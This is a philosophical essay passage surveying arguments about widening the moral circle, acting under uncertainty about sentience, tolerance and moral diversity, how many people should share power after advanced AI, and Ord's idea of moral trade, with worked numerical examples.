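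Forethought gives the second scenario less attention because it thinks shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to such a narrow target. It expects that anything strong enough to do so, such as the best arguments, would also affect AIs and aliens. But people with a less exacting idea of a good future may find the second scenario the most plausible. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must keep recognisably human values. For someone who holds this view, disagreements among humans may matter much less than whether humans remain in charge.

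The assumption about power matters most. If a person could multiply her share of power by a million instead of a hundred, she would, by the same arithmetic, get a hundredth of the best future in the first scenario. To match that in the third scenario, she would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Forethought allows for this exception and mentions that there may be other arguments against seeking power. But the exception covers the few people who could take control of a powerful state or technology, whose restraint matters most.

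## Widening the circle of moral concern

People may never agree on their values, however long they reflect, so it makes sense to look for changes that many moral views already favour. The usual candidate is widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people believe count, to include more kinds of beings. Peter Singer popularised the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he argued that altruism began as care for relatives and that reasoning extended it to others. Someone who defends her conduct to her neighbours has to give reasons they could accept, and she then finds it hard to explain why those reasons don't apply beyond her village, nation or species.

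*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) defines a community's circle as having expanded if the community now gives more consideration to some beings that it used to give less than full consideration. The definition doesn't require the change to be good, so two people can agree that a circle has expanded even if one of them thinks this was a mistake. It also doesn't account for losses. Suppose a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 and starts caring about two groups of 100. It now cares about one more group but 800 fewer individuals, and the change still counts as an expansion because of the 200 newcomers.

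### The case for making it a priority

Anthis and Paez argue from the claims that every sentient being (one that can have good or bad experiences) matters at least to some extent, and that people currently ignore the interests of many such beings. Neither claim specifies how much each being matters, so someone who believes in rights, or who ranks people far above fish, can accept both.

Anthis and Paez count about 8 billion people, more than 100 billion domestic animals (mostly chickens and fish) and perhaps over a quintillion insects and other tiny wild animals. If civilisation spreads through space, future populations could be larger still, and they might include artificial minds so unlike ours that people fail to notice their suffering. Anthis and Paez think it unlikely that women or ethnic minorities will lose the standing they have won. They worry more that the circle will stop growing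 before it includes every sentient being. Since they don't believe expansion is inevitable, they think campaigners may be able to change the direction in which values move as well as the speed.

Anthis and Paez also hope that concern for one group will lead to concern for others. William Wilberforce, who led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found the society that became the RSPCA, and the American abolitionist George Angell founded a similar one in Massachusetts. But these men were unusual, and growing wealth could have made the public kinder to both slaves and animals. Anthis and Paez cite evidence that the British slave trade was still highly profitable when Parliament banned it, which suggests that moral concern contributed to the ban but doesn't show that abolition made anyone care more about animals.

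Anthis had made a similar case in a blog post, *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, where he ranked this work above AI alignment as a way to improve the far future. One commenter replied that expanding the moral circle would rarely be decisive, because designers who care nothing for animals might still build an AI that learns values well enough to avoid repeating their mistakes. The commenter added that existing campaigns were poorly suited to preventing disasters caused by AI. Anthis and Paez think concern for farmed animals may lead to concern for less familiar beings, so the disagreement is partly about whether concern spreads in this way.

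### Unequal errors

A person who isn't sure whether a being can suffer might make the mistake of ignoring one that suffers or of protecting one that feels nothing. Many defenders of a wider circle think the first mistake is usually much worse.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a farmed animal, such as a shrimp, is sentient. If it is, a common farming practice causes it 100 units of harm. Ending the practice would make people worse off by 2 units per animal.

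| | Sentient (10%) | Not sentient (90%) | Expected cost per animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the animals | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Protect them | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By expected value, people should protect the animals, even though the money will probably be wasted. Protection is worthwhile whenever the chance that the animals are sentient is greater than the cost of protection divided by the harm it would prevent if they are. Here that threshold is 2/100, or 2%.

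A higher cost or a lower estimate of the harm can reverse the result. If protection costs 15 units per animal, ignoring the animals is better. Ignoring them is also better if a sentient shrimp would feel only a tenth as much as the table assumes, because the expected harm is then 1 unit, which is less than the 2 units it costs to prevent.

If every cost is a fixed amount per animal, the number of animals doesn't affect whether protecting them is worthwhile, because benefits and costs grow in proportion. But costs often don't scale this way. If new rules cost 5,000 units to introduce, however many animals they cover, the gain of 8 units per animal exceeds that cost only when there are more than 625 animals. Costs can also rise faster than the number of animals. Protecting 1,000 animals might cost 2 units each because farmers can easily switch to something else, while protecting a million might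 cost 20 each because food becomes scarce. The larger programme would then prevent 10 million units of expected harm but cost 20 million.

Very large populations can also overturn ordinary priorities. Suppose a quintillion insects each have a 10% chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect matters a millionth as much as a person. Together they would matter as much as 100 billion people, more than 12 times the present human population. Some readers will accept this, while others will conclude that adding up tiny weights is the wrong way to decide who matters.

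Anthis and Paez support the argument with history, saying that societies have far more often excluded beings that mattered than included beings that didn't. But we count past exclusions as errors partly because our circle now includes the excluded groups, a problem that affects all judgments made in hindsight. Mistaken inclusion has also done serious harm. If the gods of ancient religions did not exist, people killed human beings to please something that had no interests. And if early fetuses have no moral standing, treating them as persons imposes heavy burdens on women without protecting anyone who has moral standing. The argument from unequal errors is therefore strong when protection demands little of others, but has to be made again for each case in which it demands more.

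### Measuring the circle

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) devised the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that measures how far people's moral concern extends. It lists 30 entities in ten categories, including relatives, fellow citizens, murderers, chimpanzees, bees, rose bushes and coral reefs. Respondents place each one in an inner circle (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes of moral concern (1) or outside the boundary (0), so total scores run from 0 to 90.

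The researchers tested the scale on six samples. After exclusions, five consisted of American online workers (117, 119, 289, 91 and 87 people) and the sixth of 89 first-year psychology students in Australia. In the first sample, the average score was about 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by other human groups, the animals people consider most sentient, and then natural places, other animals and plants. Murderers, terrorists and child molesters ranked lowest, below rose bushes.

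People with higher scores were more willing to give up something for others. In the sample of 289, scores correlated at 0.25 with willingness to die to save various people, animals and natural things in an imagined case involving a dictator. Only one finding from the six studies concerns what people did. Some of the Australian students agreed to write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee named Tommy, and each extra point on the scale went with about 6% higher odds of agreeing, though the result was only just statistically significant.

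Does concern for one group predict concern for others? In the first sample it did, to a degree that varied a great deal:

| Concern for | and concern for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows | Chickens, fish and bees | 0.81 |
| Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows | Natural places | 0.52 |
| Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows | Stigmatised people, such as refugees | 0.48 |
| Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows | Human outgroups, such as foreigners | 0.36 |
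| Human outgroups | Natural places | 0.15 |
| Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows | Murderers and other villains | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.36 means that differences in concern for foreigners account for about 13% of the differences in concern for these animals. Some of the correlation may come from people who give everything high ratings. Kirkland et al. (2022), who compared 36 countries, note that some people value nature above human outgroups and others do the opposite. Anthis and Paez also need more than a correlation, because their argument requires that making people care more about one group leads them to care more about another. Concern for one group can exist without concern for another. For example, the Nazi government passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, the year it began to drive Jews out of public life.

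### Politics and the size of the circle

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of how moral concern varies with politics. The largest used volunteers from a research website, most of them liberals. Among about 13,000 people, conservatism correlated at −0.41 with valuing peace and equality for everyone and at 0.46 with valuing national security. Among about 14,000, it correlated at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity. Conservatives reported slightly more love for their families and liberals slightly more for their friends, but both correlations were below 0.07.

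In two smaller studies, people distributed "moral units" among 16 circles, from immediate family to all things in existence. When 131 people had a fixed number of units, conservatives gave a larger share to human beings, with a correlation of 0.32. When 263 people could give as many units as they liked, the correlation fell to 0.14, and liberals and conservatives gave about the same total.

A heatmap from the fixed-units study later spread online as supposed proof that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), Kyle Fiore Law and three colleagues tested that claim with a representative American sample of 1,000 people, four earlier online samples totalling 3,201, and a new sample of 899. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people across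 the political spectrum generally put those closest to them first. Liberals extended more concern to distant beings without reporting less for close ones, but politics often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation. When participants had to divide 100 points, liberals gave more to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends.

Caring about more beings therefore doesn't seem to make people care less about their families, but spending more on distant beings does leave less for everyone else. Someone who thinks we owe most to those close to us can welcome the wider concern but oppose the spending. Marshall et al. (2025) describe a growing reaction of this kind, whose supporters want to cultivate an ordered love that starts at home. These surveys can't show which side is right.

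### Whether the circle has really widened

Singer's account suggests that the moral circle has expanded fairly steadily over a long period. Gwern Branwen's essay *The narrowing circle* (2019) argues that this impression comes from leaving out everyone who has lost moral standing. A historian who lists only the groups that people now include will always find that the circle has grown.

Branwen's most striking example is gods and spirits. People in ancient societies respected the wishes of many supernatural beings and looked after their property, but most modern societies ignore nearly all of them. The dead have also lost much of their claim on the living. He also thinks the circle has narrowed in the treatment of farmed animals, infants and disabled people.

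The natural reply is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them, which is a change of mind about facts. Someone who no longer leaves out food for a spirit hasn't become more selfish. But part of the case against slavery was factual too, since slaveholders' claims about the people they enslaved were false. If we leave out changes that rest on facts when we count the ways moral concern has narrowed, we should also leave them out when we count the ways it has widened, which makes the list of purely moral expansions shorter.

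Farmed animals are a harder case for Singer's supporters, because people still believe these animals exist. Anthis and Paez distinguish the circle people describe when asked from the one their choices imply. In one survey, about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet about 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5% or 6% since 1999. Anthis and Paez conclude that the circle people describe seems to be expanding in some societies, while the one they act on has clearly narrowed. They also mention that some Roman philosophers included all animals in discussions of natural rights, while most of their modern successors did not.

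The historical record supports only a narrower claim, that many societies have extended legal and moral standing to more human beings over the past few centuries. That period is too short, and the societies influenced one another too much, to show a law of history. If moral concern doesn't widen by itself, the case for campaigning is stronger, because whether the change happens depends more on what people do.

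### Is a wider circle good on almost every view?

Moral views disagree about what gives a being standing. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, sorts them by whether they appeal to reason, as Kant did, to sentience, as Jeremy Bentham did, to life itself, or to relationships such as membership of the human species. These views don't describe larger and smaller versions of one circle:

| Basis of standing | Farmed fish | A forest's trees | A machine that reasons but feels nothing |
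|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Out | Out | In |
| Sentience | In, if they can suffer | Out | Out |
| Life | In | In | Out |
| Human relationships | Out | Out | Out |

A society that began to base moral concern on the ability to reason instead of on species might include a machine that can reason but not feel, and exclude newborn babies. This would both widen and narrow its circle of concern, and a sentientist, who bases moral concern on the capacity to feel, would condemn both changes.

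Anthis and Paez answer that they only want to add sentient beings, without removing anyone. Someone who bases moral claims on reason or kinship may still think the newcomers have no claim of their own, but she need not regard kindness to fish as wrong. On most views, such kindness is good or neutral as long as it uses few resources. The agreement breaks down when resources are limited. Anthis and Paez imagine a community that gives a share of its goods to beings that turn out to have no claim to them, and leaves its original members much worse off. If those members were the only ones with a claim, the community has seriously wronged them.

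Widening the circle can also force a choice between the interests of those included. Conservationists have shot tens of thousands of feral goats on the Galápagos Islands to save native plants and tortoises. Someone who values ecosystems or species may think this was right, while someone who values each goat's life may think it was a massacre. The conflict would be greater if most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, as several philosophers believe. Some of these philosophers want people to relieve that suffering, even by redesigning nature, which would horrify many environmentalists. Other philosophers regard wild animals as sovereign communities that people should leave alone. Observers who agree that the circle should include wild animals may therefore disagree about whether to kill some of them, relieve their suffering or leave them alone.

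### When wider concern does harm

Vinding (2018), in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, considers expansion urgent and important but warns that compassion alone could make things worse. He quotes Brian Tomasik, who observes that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, without thinking much about how the animals live there. In Crimston's data, concern for animals and concern for natural places tended to go together, which fits Tomasik's observation. People who come to care about digital minds might likewise want to create a great many of them.

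Suppose a society that cares about digital minds halves the suffering of each one but creates ten times as many. Total suffering is then five times as large. This could be a disaster in Vinding's view, because he gives priority to preventing suffering, though someone who thinks that happy lives can make up for miserable ones might call it a triumph. Vinding's remedy is to promote concern about suffering in particular, but fewer moral views support that than support widening the circle of moral concern.

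A less divisive reply is that people who care about a being but misunderstand its interests can correct their mistake as they learn more, whereas people who don't care at all have no reason to look for it. This is plausible for farmed animals, whose needs scientists can study. It is weaker if the misunderstanding becomes permanent, or if the disagreement is about values, such as whether a deer's freedom matters more than its hunger, which research on deer can't settle.

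Campaigns can also turn people against the beings they are meant to help. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that attempts to widen the circle may backfire enough to do no good on average, or even do harm. Anthis and Paez cite research linking right-wing authoritarian attitudes with seeing vegetarianism as a threat. In *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that advocates who care about the far future should put the long-term health of their movement ahead of quick gains and avoid provoking a lasting backlash.

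Abolitionists provoked fierce hostility too, and a movement that avoided all offence would probably have achieved nothing. But Baumann's advice makes sense where two campaigns would do similar good in the short run. A campaign to ban cages gives its opponents less to resent than one that calls them murderers. If concern for animals became identified with a single political party, half the country might reject it for reasons unrelated to animals.

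### Acting before we know who is sentient

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch have proposed ways to treat beings whose sentience is in doubt. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that if the evidence leaves a realistic chance that a being matters, we should give it some consideration when we decide how to treat it. He and Robert Long used a threshold of one in a thousand to illustrate this in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023). They argued that some AI systems would pass it by 2030, even on fairly sceptical assumptions about what sentience requires. We may still give less weight to the interests of a being that passes the threshold if it is unlikely to be sentient or could feel very little.

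In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is also good enough for people to identify what might harm it and design precautions. He sets no numerical threshold for a realistic possibility. He counts octopuses, crabs and insects as sentience candidates. Birch thinks it would be reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk without asking which precautions would be proportionate. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide this after hearing from experts. The panels would check that a precaution is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks.

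Sebo and Birch would both take the shrimp in the earlier example seriously, but neither would insist on protecting them no matter what that required. They differ more over beings we know almost nothing about. Sebo can give slight weight to a creature with a 1% chance of being sentient even if nobody knows what would hurt it. Birch would want more research before asking a panel to choose precautions.

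The difference is clearer in the case of artificial minds. Birch warns that a language model trained on human writing can imitate the behaviour we normally treat as a sign of feeling, which he calls the gaming problem. A chatbot's complaint of pain is therefore poor evidence that it is in pain, and investigators would have to examine how it works internally. He also thinks regulation should stay ahead of the technology, because waiting for a clear case could mean acting too late. Sebo agrees that behaviour can mislead, but he stresses more the chance that we are wrong about which kinds of system can feel.

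Sebo's approach depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. If protecting the shrimp is worthwhile above a 2% chance of sentience, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle what to do. Birch avoids false precision by leaving the judgement to a citizens' panel, but the panel can't include the shrimp or computer programs it makes decisions about. A panel in 1750 with no enslaved members might have found very few precautions to protect enslaved people proportionate.

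## Tolerance and a diversity of moral views

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and presented it to their Quaker meeting. Their fellow Quakers set it aside, and their regional body did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. Pennsylvania let religious dissenters live and speak largely as they chose, which gave opposition to slavery time to spread. Tolerance means leaving alone views or practices that one thinks wrong, and in Pennsylvania it protected slaveholders as well as critics of slavery.

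### Mill's argument from fallibility

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he can't be wrong. Most people admit they are fallible but trust whatever everyone around them believes, and Mill points out that the causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Silencing a true opinion takes away everyone's chance to correct a mistake, and silencing a false one takes away the clearer understanding of the truth that people gain by defending it.

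Mill also considers the objection that governments should be able to ban a doctrine on the same terms as they levy taxes and fight wars. They do those things on the basis of opinions that may be mistaken, and nobody says they are claiming to be infallible. He answers that we may rely on an opinion if nobody has refuted it despite having every opportunity, and a ban takes that opportunity away.

Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a new value is an improvement. If it is a mistake, critics who can speak freely have an 80% chance of producing a powerful objection within a century. If it is an improvement, they have only a 10% chance. If a century passes without such an objection, her confidence should rise to 0.63/0.69, or about 91%. But if critics risk prison, she would expect silence whether or not the value is an improvement, so her confidence should stay at 70%.

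Mill overstates when he says that censors assume they are infallible, since a censor who is only 95% sure may still think a ban is worth the risk. His argument still holds, because the ban removes evidence that would have shown whether 95% was too high. Mill also rejects the idea that governments may protect a belief because it is useful, whether or not it is true, since people can be just as wrong about what is useful.

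People have other reasons for tolerance. Some think that everyone is entitled to live by her own convictions, so they would respect a neighbour's religion even if they were certain it was false. Others tolerate their opponents because fighting them would do too much harm. The Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants limited rights in 1598, after decades of civil war. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when he no longer needed the truce. Mill's argument is a more stable basis for tolerance than a truce because it applies to the strong as well as the weak. But it gives little protection to someone who keeps her unusual opinions to herself, since nobody can learn from them.

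### Trying more values and sharing fewer mistakes

Diversity could help people in the future judge values by giving them more ways of life to compare. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus, 2018) describes moral diversity as a resource that free societies use to discover better ways of living. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who welcome unusual moral visions, though not those of Nazis. They expect most of these visions to be mistaken, but think a few may prove to be real advances, as the first abolitionists' did.

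The benefit of tolerance depends on how well people can tell improvements from mistakes. Suppose small groups try 100 unusual values, of which two are improvements and 98 are mistakes. If the wider society adopts 90% of the improvements and 10% of the mistakes, it will adopt about two good values and ten bad ones. The good values would outnumber the bad only if society adopted less than 2% of the mistakes.

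Diversity could also make it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem with voters who each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two options. If they judge independently, a majority of 100 voters will be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 600 more than 99% of the time. If they all copy one leader, the majority will be right only 55% of the time, however many voters there are.

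The theorem can also work in reverse. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 600 will almost certainly be wrong. Defenders of the theorem say that voters need only do slightly better than a coin toss, but Schamberger doubts that we can assume this on moral questions, since prejudice and self-interest can make people do worse. In Jamaica in 1750 the voters were free white men, and adding more voters of the same kind would not have made their verdict on slavery more reliable. Different views help if their biases point in different directions and partly cancel out.

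### A theorem about diverse problem-solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a bolder claim, that "diversity trumps ability". In their simulation, 2,000 positions form a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver is a search rule with three step sizes. For example, a rule with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the positions that many places ahead, in that order. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a team, each rule starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no member can find a higher value.

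With steps of up to 12 places, there are 1,320 possible rules. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best rules reached an average value of 92.6, while teams of ten random rules reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20 places, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best rules tended to resemble one another, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group of problem-solvers will do better than an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger pool. They assume that no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, that at least one can improve any given solution short of the best, and that one performs better than all the others.

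Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, replied that the theorem is incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem needs the added assumption that no two solutions have the same value. It also allows unlimited copies of each problem-solver. Suppose there are only six kinds of problem-solver. A random group of 50 will almost certainly include all six, and together they always find the best solution. But if we draw 10,000 and choose the best 50, we will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best one, which do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares all the kinds of problem-solver working together with the best one working alone.

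Thompson reproduced the simulation result but disputed its explanation. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should do best, but the teams she built with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Several researchers have published replies to Thompson. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, supports her and argues that ability matters more than diversity under more realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the original models and finds that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

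Even if the theorem were sound, we could learn little from it about values. Romaniega points out that it assumes all the problem-solvers use the same measure of how good each solution is and differ only in how they search. A planter and an abolitionist in 1750 disagreed about the measure itself. If the abolitionist had proposed emancipation, the planter would have judged it worse and proposed going back. If every change had required them both to agree, slavery would have continued. The simulation also provides the exact value of any position that is checked, whereas people who try a new way of life still have to argue about whether it went well.

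The result is more relevant where people share an aim but disagree about the means. People who all want to prevent famine may benefit from looking for solutions in different ways.

### Why tolerance scores well on many views

Tolerance can be a good compromise for someone who doesn't know which view is right. Suppose an observer divides her credence among three religions, giving them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. According to each religion, a state that enforces it has a value of 10, a state that enforces another religion has a value of −10, and a state that leaves everyone free to worship has a value of 6. Enforcing the religion she finds most credible has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Tolerance has an expected value of 6, because its value is 6 whichever religion is right. Enforcement would be better only if her credence in one religion were above 0.8.

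The example works because each religion loses only a little when other people worship differently. That isn't true of every practice. Take any practice that a moral view requires people to suppress, and set the score for suppressing it at 0. Since the view ranks suppression above tolerance, tolerance must have a negative score on it. For slavery, the score could be enormously negative:

| Option | Slavery is permissible (credence 0.9) | Slavery is gravely wrong (credence 0.1) | Expected score |
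|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress slavery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerate slavery | 10 | −100 | −1 |

As with the planter who was 99% sure, a small doubt can change which option is better if the scores are on the same scale. Tolerance would be better here only if the credence that slavery is gravely wrong were below 1/11, or about 9%.

U.S. Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide for themselves whether to allow slavery, and said he did not care which way they voted. In their debates of 1858, Abraham Lincoln answered that nobody who thought slavery wrong could say that. Douglas's policy looked neutral only to people who had already decided that slavery wasn't a serious wrong. It also tolerated differences only among white settlers, since enslaved people had no vote.

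Mill thinks people should be free to live as they choose only if they leave others equally free, so his principle doesn't protect slavery. But to apply the principle, we need to know who counts as one of the others. Someone who thinks a fetus or a pig has the same standing as a person will say that we shouldn't tolerate abortion or pig farming. Tolerance can't settle such disputes, because each side sets the limits of tolerance according to its own view of who counts.

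Schwitzgebel holds that diversity of moral opinion is also valuable for its own sake. He asks us to imagine a distant planet we will never see, and expects most people to hope that its inhabitants disagree about values rather than all think alike. A reader of his post objected that it sounds odd to want a variety of decisions when some may be seriously wrong. Schwitzgebel limits his claim to reasonable disagreement. Few people today would call a disagreement about owning slaves reasonable, though many of Mill's readers in 1859 would have.

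### The paradox of tolerance

Tolerant societies also have to decide what to do about people who would end tolerance. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that if a society tolerates everyone, including those ready to destroy it, the intolerant may win and tolerance will disappear. He called this the paradox of tolerance.

Popper thought it would be unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as rational argument could counter them and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to argue, or might answer arguments with fists and pistols. This position is more cautious than that of the people who often cite him to justify banning hateful opinions.

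Identifying such movements in advance is difficult. Suppose ten of a country's 1,000 radical movements would end free debate if they came to power. A careful security service identifies nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. If it bans every movement it flags, only about 15% of the banned movements would be dangerous. Governments also have a motive to call their critics enemies of freedom. Still, the bans might be justified if even one of the nine would have ended free debate for centuries. A society can avoid much of this guesswork by punishing what people do, such as attacking opponents or refusing to leave office after losing an election, but that may come too late if a movement obeys the law until it controls the police.

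### Values that spread well

Mill hoped that free discussion would favour the truth. Reason notes that MacAskill compares his morally exploratory world to the competition Mill had in mind, in which the best ideas win. But the values that win are the ones that spread best, and they may not be correct.

Suppose 1% of people hold a mistaken value that leads them to have large families and shun anyone who abandons it. This makes the ratio of followers to everyone else grow by 10% each generation. After 50 generations, that ratio will be about 117 times as large (1.1⁵⁰), and followers will be 54% of the population.

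Good arguments can also help a value spread. If they give the rest of the population a 5% advantage, the mistaken value will reach only about 9% after 50 generations. It will still reach a majority after about 100, because even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. True views will prevail only if good arguments affect what people believe more strongly than all other influences, and nobody has measured whether they do.

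Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He expected only that people would keep rediscovering a true opinion until it appeared in favourable circumstances. The selection objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats a value's popularity as evidence for it. It is less damaging to tolerance, because censorship is subject to selection too. Censors enforce the values of people who are good at gaining power, and that ability seems an even worse guide to what is right.

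### How many people should share power

A society might tolerate every opinion and still leave all the important decisions to a few people who think alike. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) estimates how many powerholders would be best for reaching a nearly ideal future if advanced AI let power become concentrated. Its models suggest between 10,000 and a million, assuming the powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

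Part of the argument is that people with the right values and a strong commitment to them may be very rare. Forethought calls them "bodhisattvas" and guesses that they make up between one person in four and one in a million. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, and most people are "easygoers" who don't care what happens in remote galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future will have *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. A few bodhisattvas can therefore achieve a great deal if the easygoers will sell or trade away what they don't want.

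Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 a rival, the expected share of the possible value is:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |

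If there are no destroyers, adding people helps until the group almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival, and then makes no difference on average, but if there are destroyers, adding people eventually makes the outcome worse. Forethought worries less about this danger because it thinks a single person probably couldn't do that much damage.

Diversity among powerholders might also improve their thinking because, unlike a dictator, they would have equals to challenge them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one. Expanding the group further, up to about 10,000, makes it more likely to include someone who will develop a rare moral view that contains an important insight. Adding people beyond that matters less, because somebody in the group will probably already be curious enough to investigate every known view.

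Forethought gives many caveats about these figures. The figures depend heavily on guesses about how common each type of person is, and they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who seize it. They also assume that, on the correct moral view, twice the resources produce twice the value. Forethought's best guess is that more diversity would be better than the models suggest. People who seized power together would probably also resemble one another, so a hundred of them might provide little more diversity than one. Forethought concludes that preventing takeovers by small groups matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

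### Limits that follow from fallibility

Mill's argument protects opinions far more widely than practices. It protects a person who argues for slavery, as long as others can answer him, but not the US House of Representatives' refusal, from 1836 to 1844, to consider petitions against slavery. Someone who admits she may be wrong has a reason to stop people from silencing critics, attacking opponents, cancelling elections or preventing dissidents from leaving, because these acts make mistakes harder to find and correct.

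This gives her a reason to oppose slavery before she has decided whether it is wrong, because slaveholders were suppressing the testimony of the people who knew most about it. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and courts in the slave states would not let them testify against white people.

Because we could be wrong, we also have reason to limit tolerance when a practice does permanent harm and banning it does not. This is the same reasoning used in the argument against hanging. It also applies to human sacrifice, although believers could reply that a ban would do permanent harm too, if the gods destroyed the harvest or abandoned the people.

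None of these limits would stop a slaveholder who taught his slaves to read, let them testify and petition, and did them no permanent injury. They also do little to protect chickens, which have no opinions to suppress. She can object to slavery or to caging hens for the victims' sake only if she has some confidence in a moral view about how they should be treated.

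## Trade between people with different moral views

Someone who is sure that hens shouldn't live in cages may fail to persuade people to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and she may not have enough votes for a ban. She can still offer the buyers something in return for stopping. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as exchange that is possible because people's moral views differ. In the simplest cases, both people think the exchange makes the world better.

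### The vegetarian and the donor

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that meat production causes, and she gives about $100 a year to charities for the poor. Her friend Paul gives such charities 10% of his income. He eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and he thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

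Paul and Victoria make this trade without persuading each other of anything. Paul gives up meat because Victoria will give several hundred dollars a year to the poor if he does. She still cares much less about poverty than about animals, but for a modest sum she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

To put numbers on the gains, suppose Victoria earns $50,000, so that her giving rises from $100 to $500. We can measure each result by how much of their own money Victoria and Paul would pay for it. The figures below are invented:

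| | Worth to Paul | Worth to Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| The poor receive an extra $400 | 400 | 100 |
| Paul gives up meat | −150 | 1,000 |
| Victoria has $400 less | 0 | −400 |
| Total | 250 | 700 |

Neither would do their part unless the other did too, since Paul would lose 150 and Victoria 300. If both do their parts, both gain. With these figures, any extra donation between $150 and about $1,333 would leave both better off, so they may still disagree about the amount.

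Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then considers the two opposing donations equivalent to $500 for their own side, and should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

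### Two kinds of trust

Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his side of the deal. Ord calls this factual trust. It is harder to establish here than when buying something in a shop, because Paul eats most of his meals out of her sight and the deal has no end date. Friends may believe each other, and Paul can ask to see receipts for Victoria's donations. They could also each hand a deposit to a third party. Victoria would gain $300 by secretly stopping her extra donations, so a deposit of $5,000 and a 10% chance of discovery would deter her.

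Ord notes that people who judge acts only by their results can be awkward trading partners, because under most versions of their view, they should break a deal if nobody would ever find out. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break a promise is easier to trade with.

Victoria also needs to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. Contracts can't help here, and Paul may not know what he would have done in five years' time. If there is a 30% chance that he would have become a vegetarian without the deal, his promise is worth 700 to Victoria instead of 1,000. She should still accept in that case, but not if the chance is above 70%.

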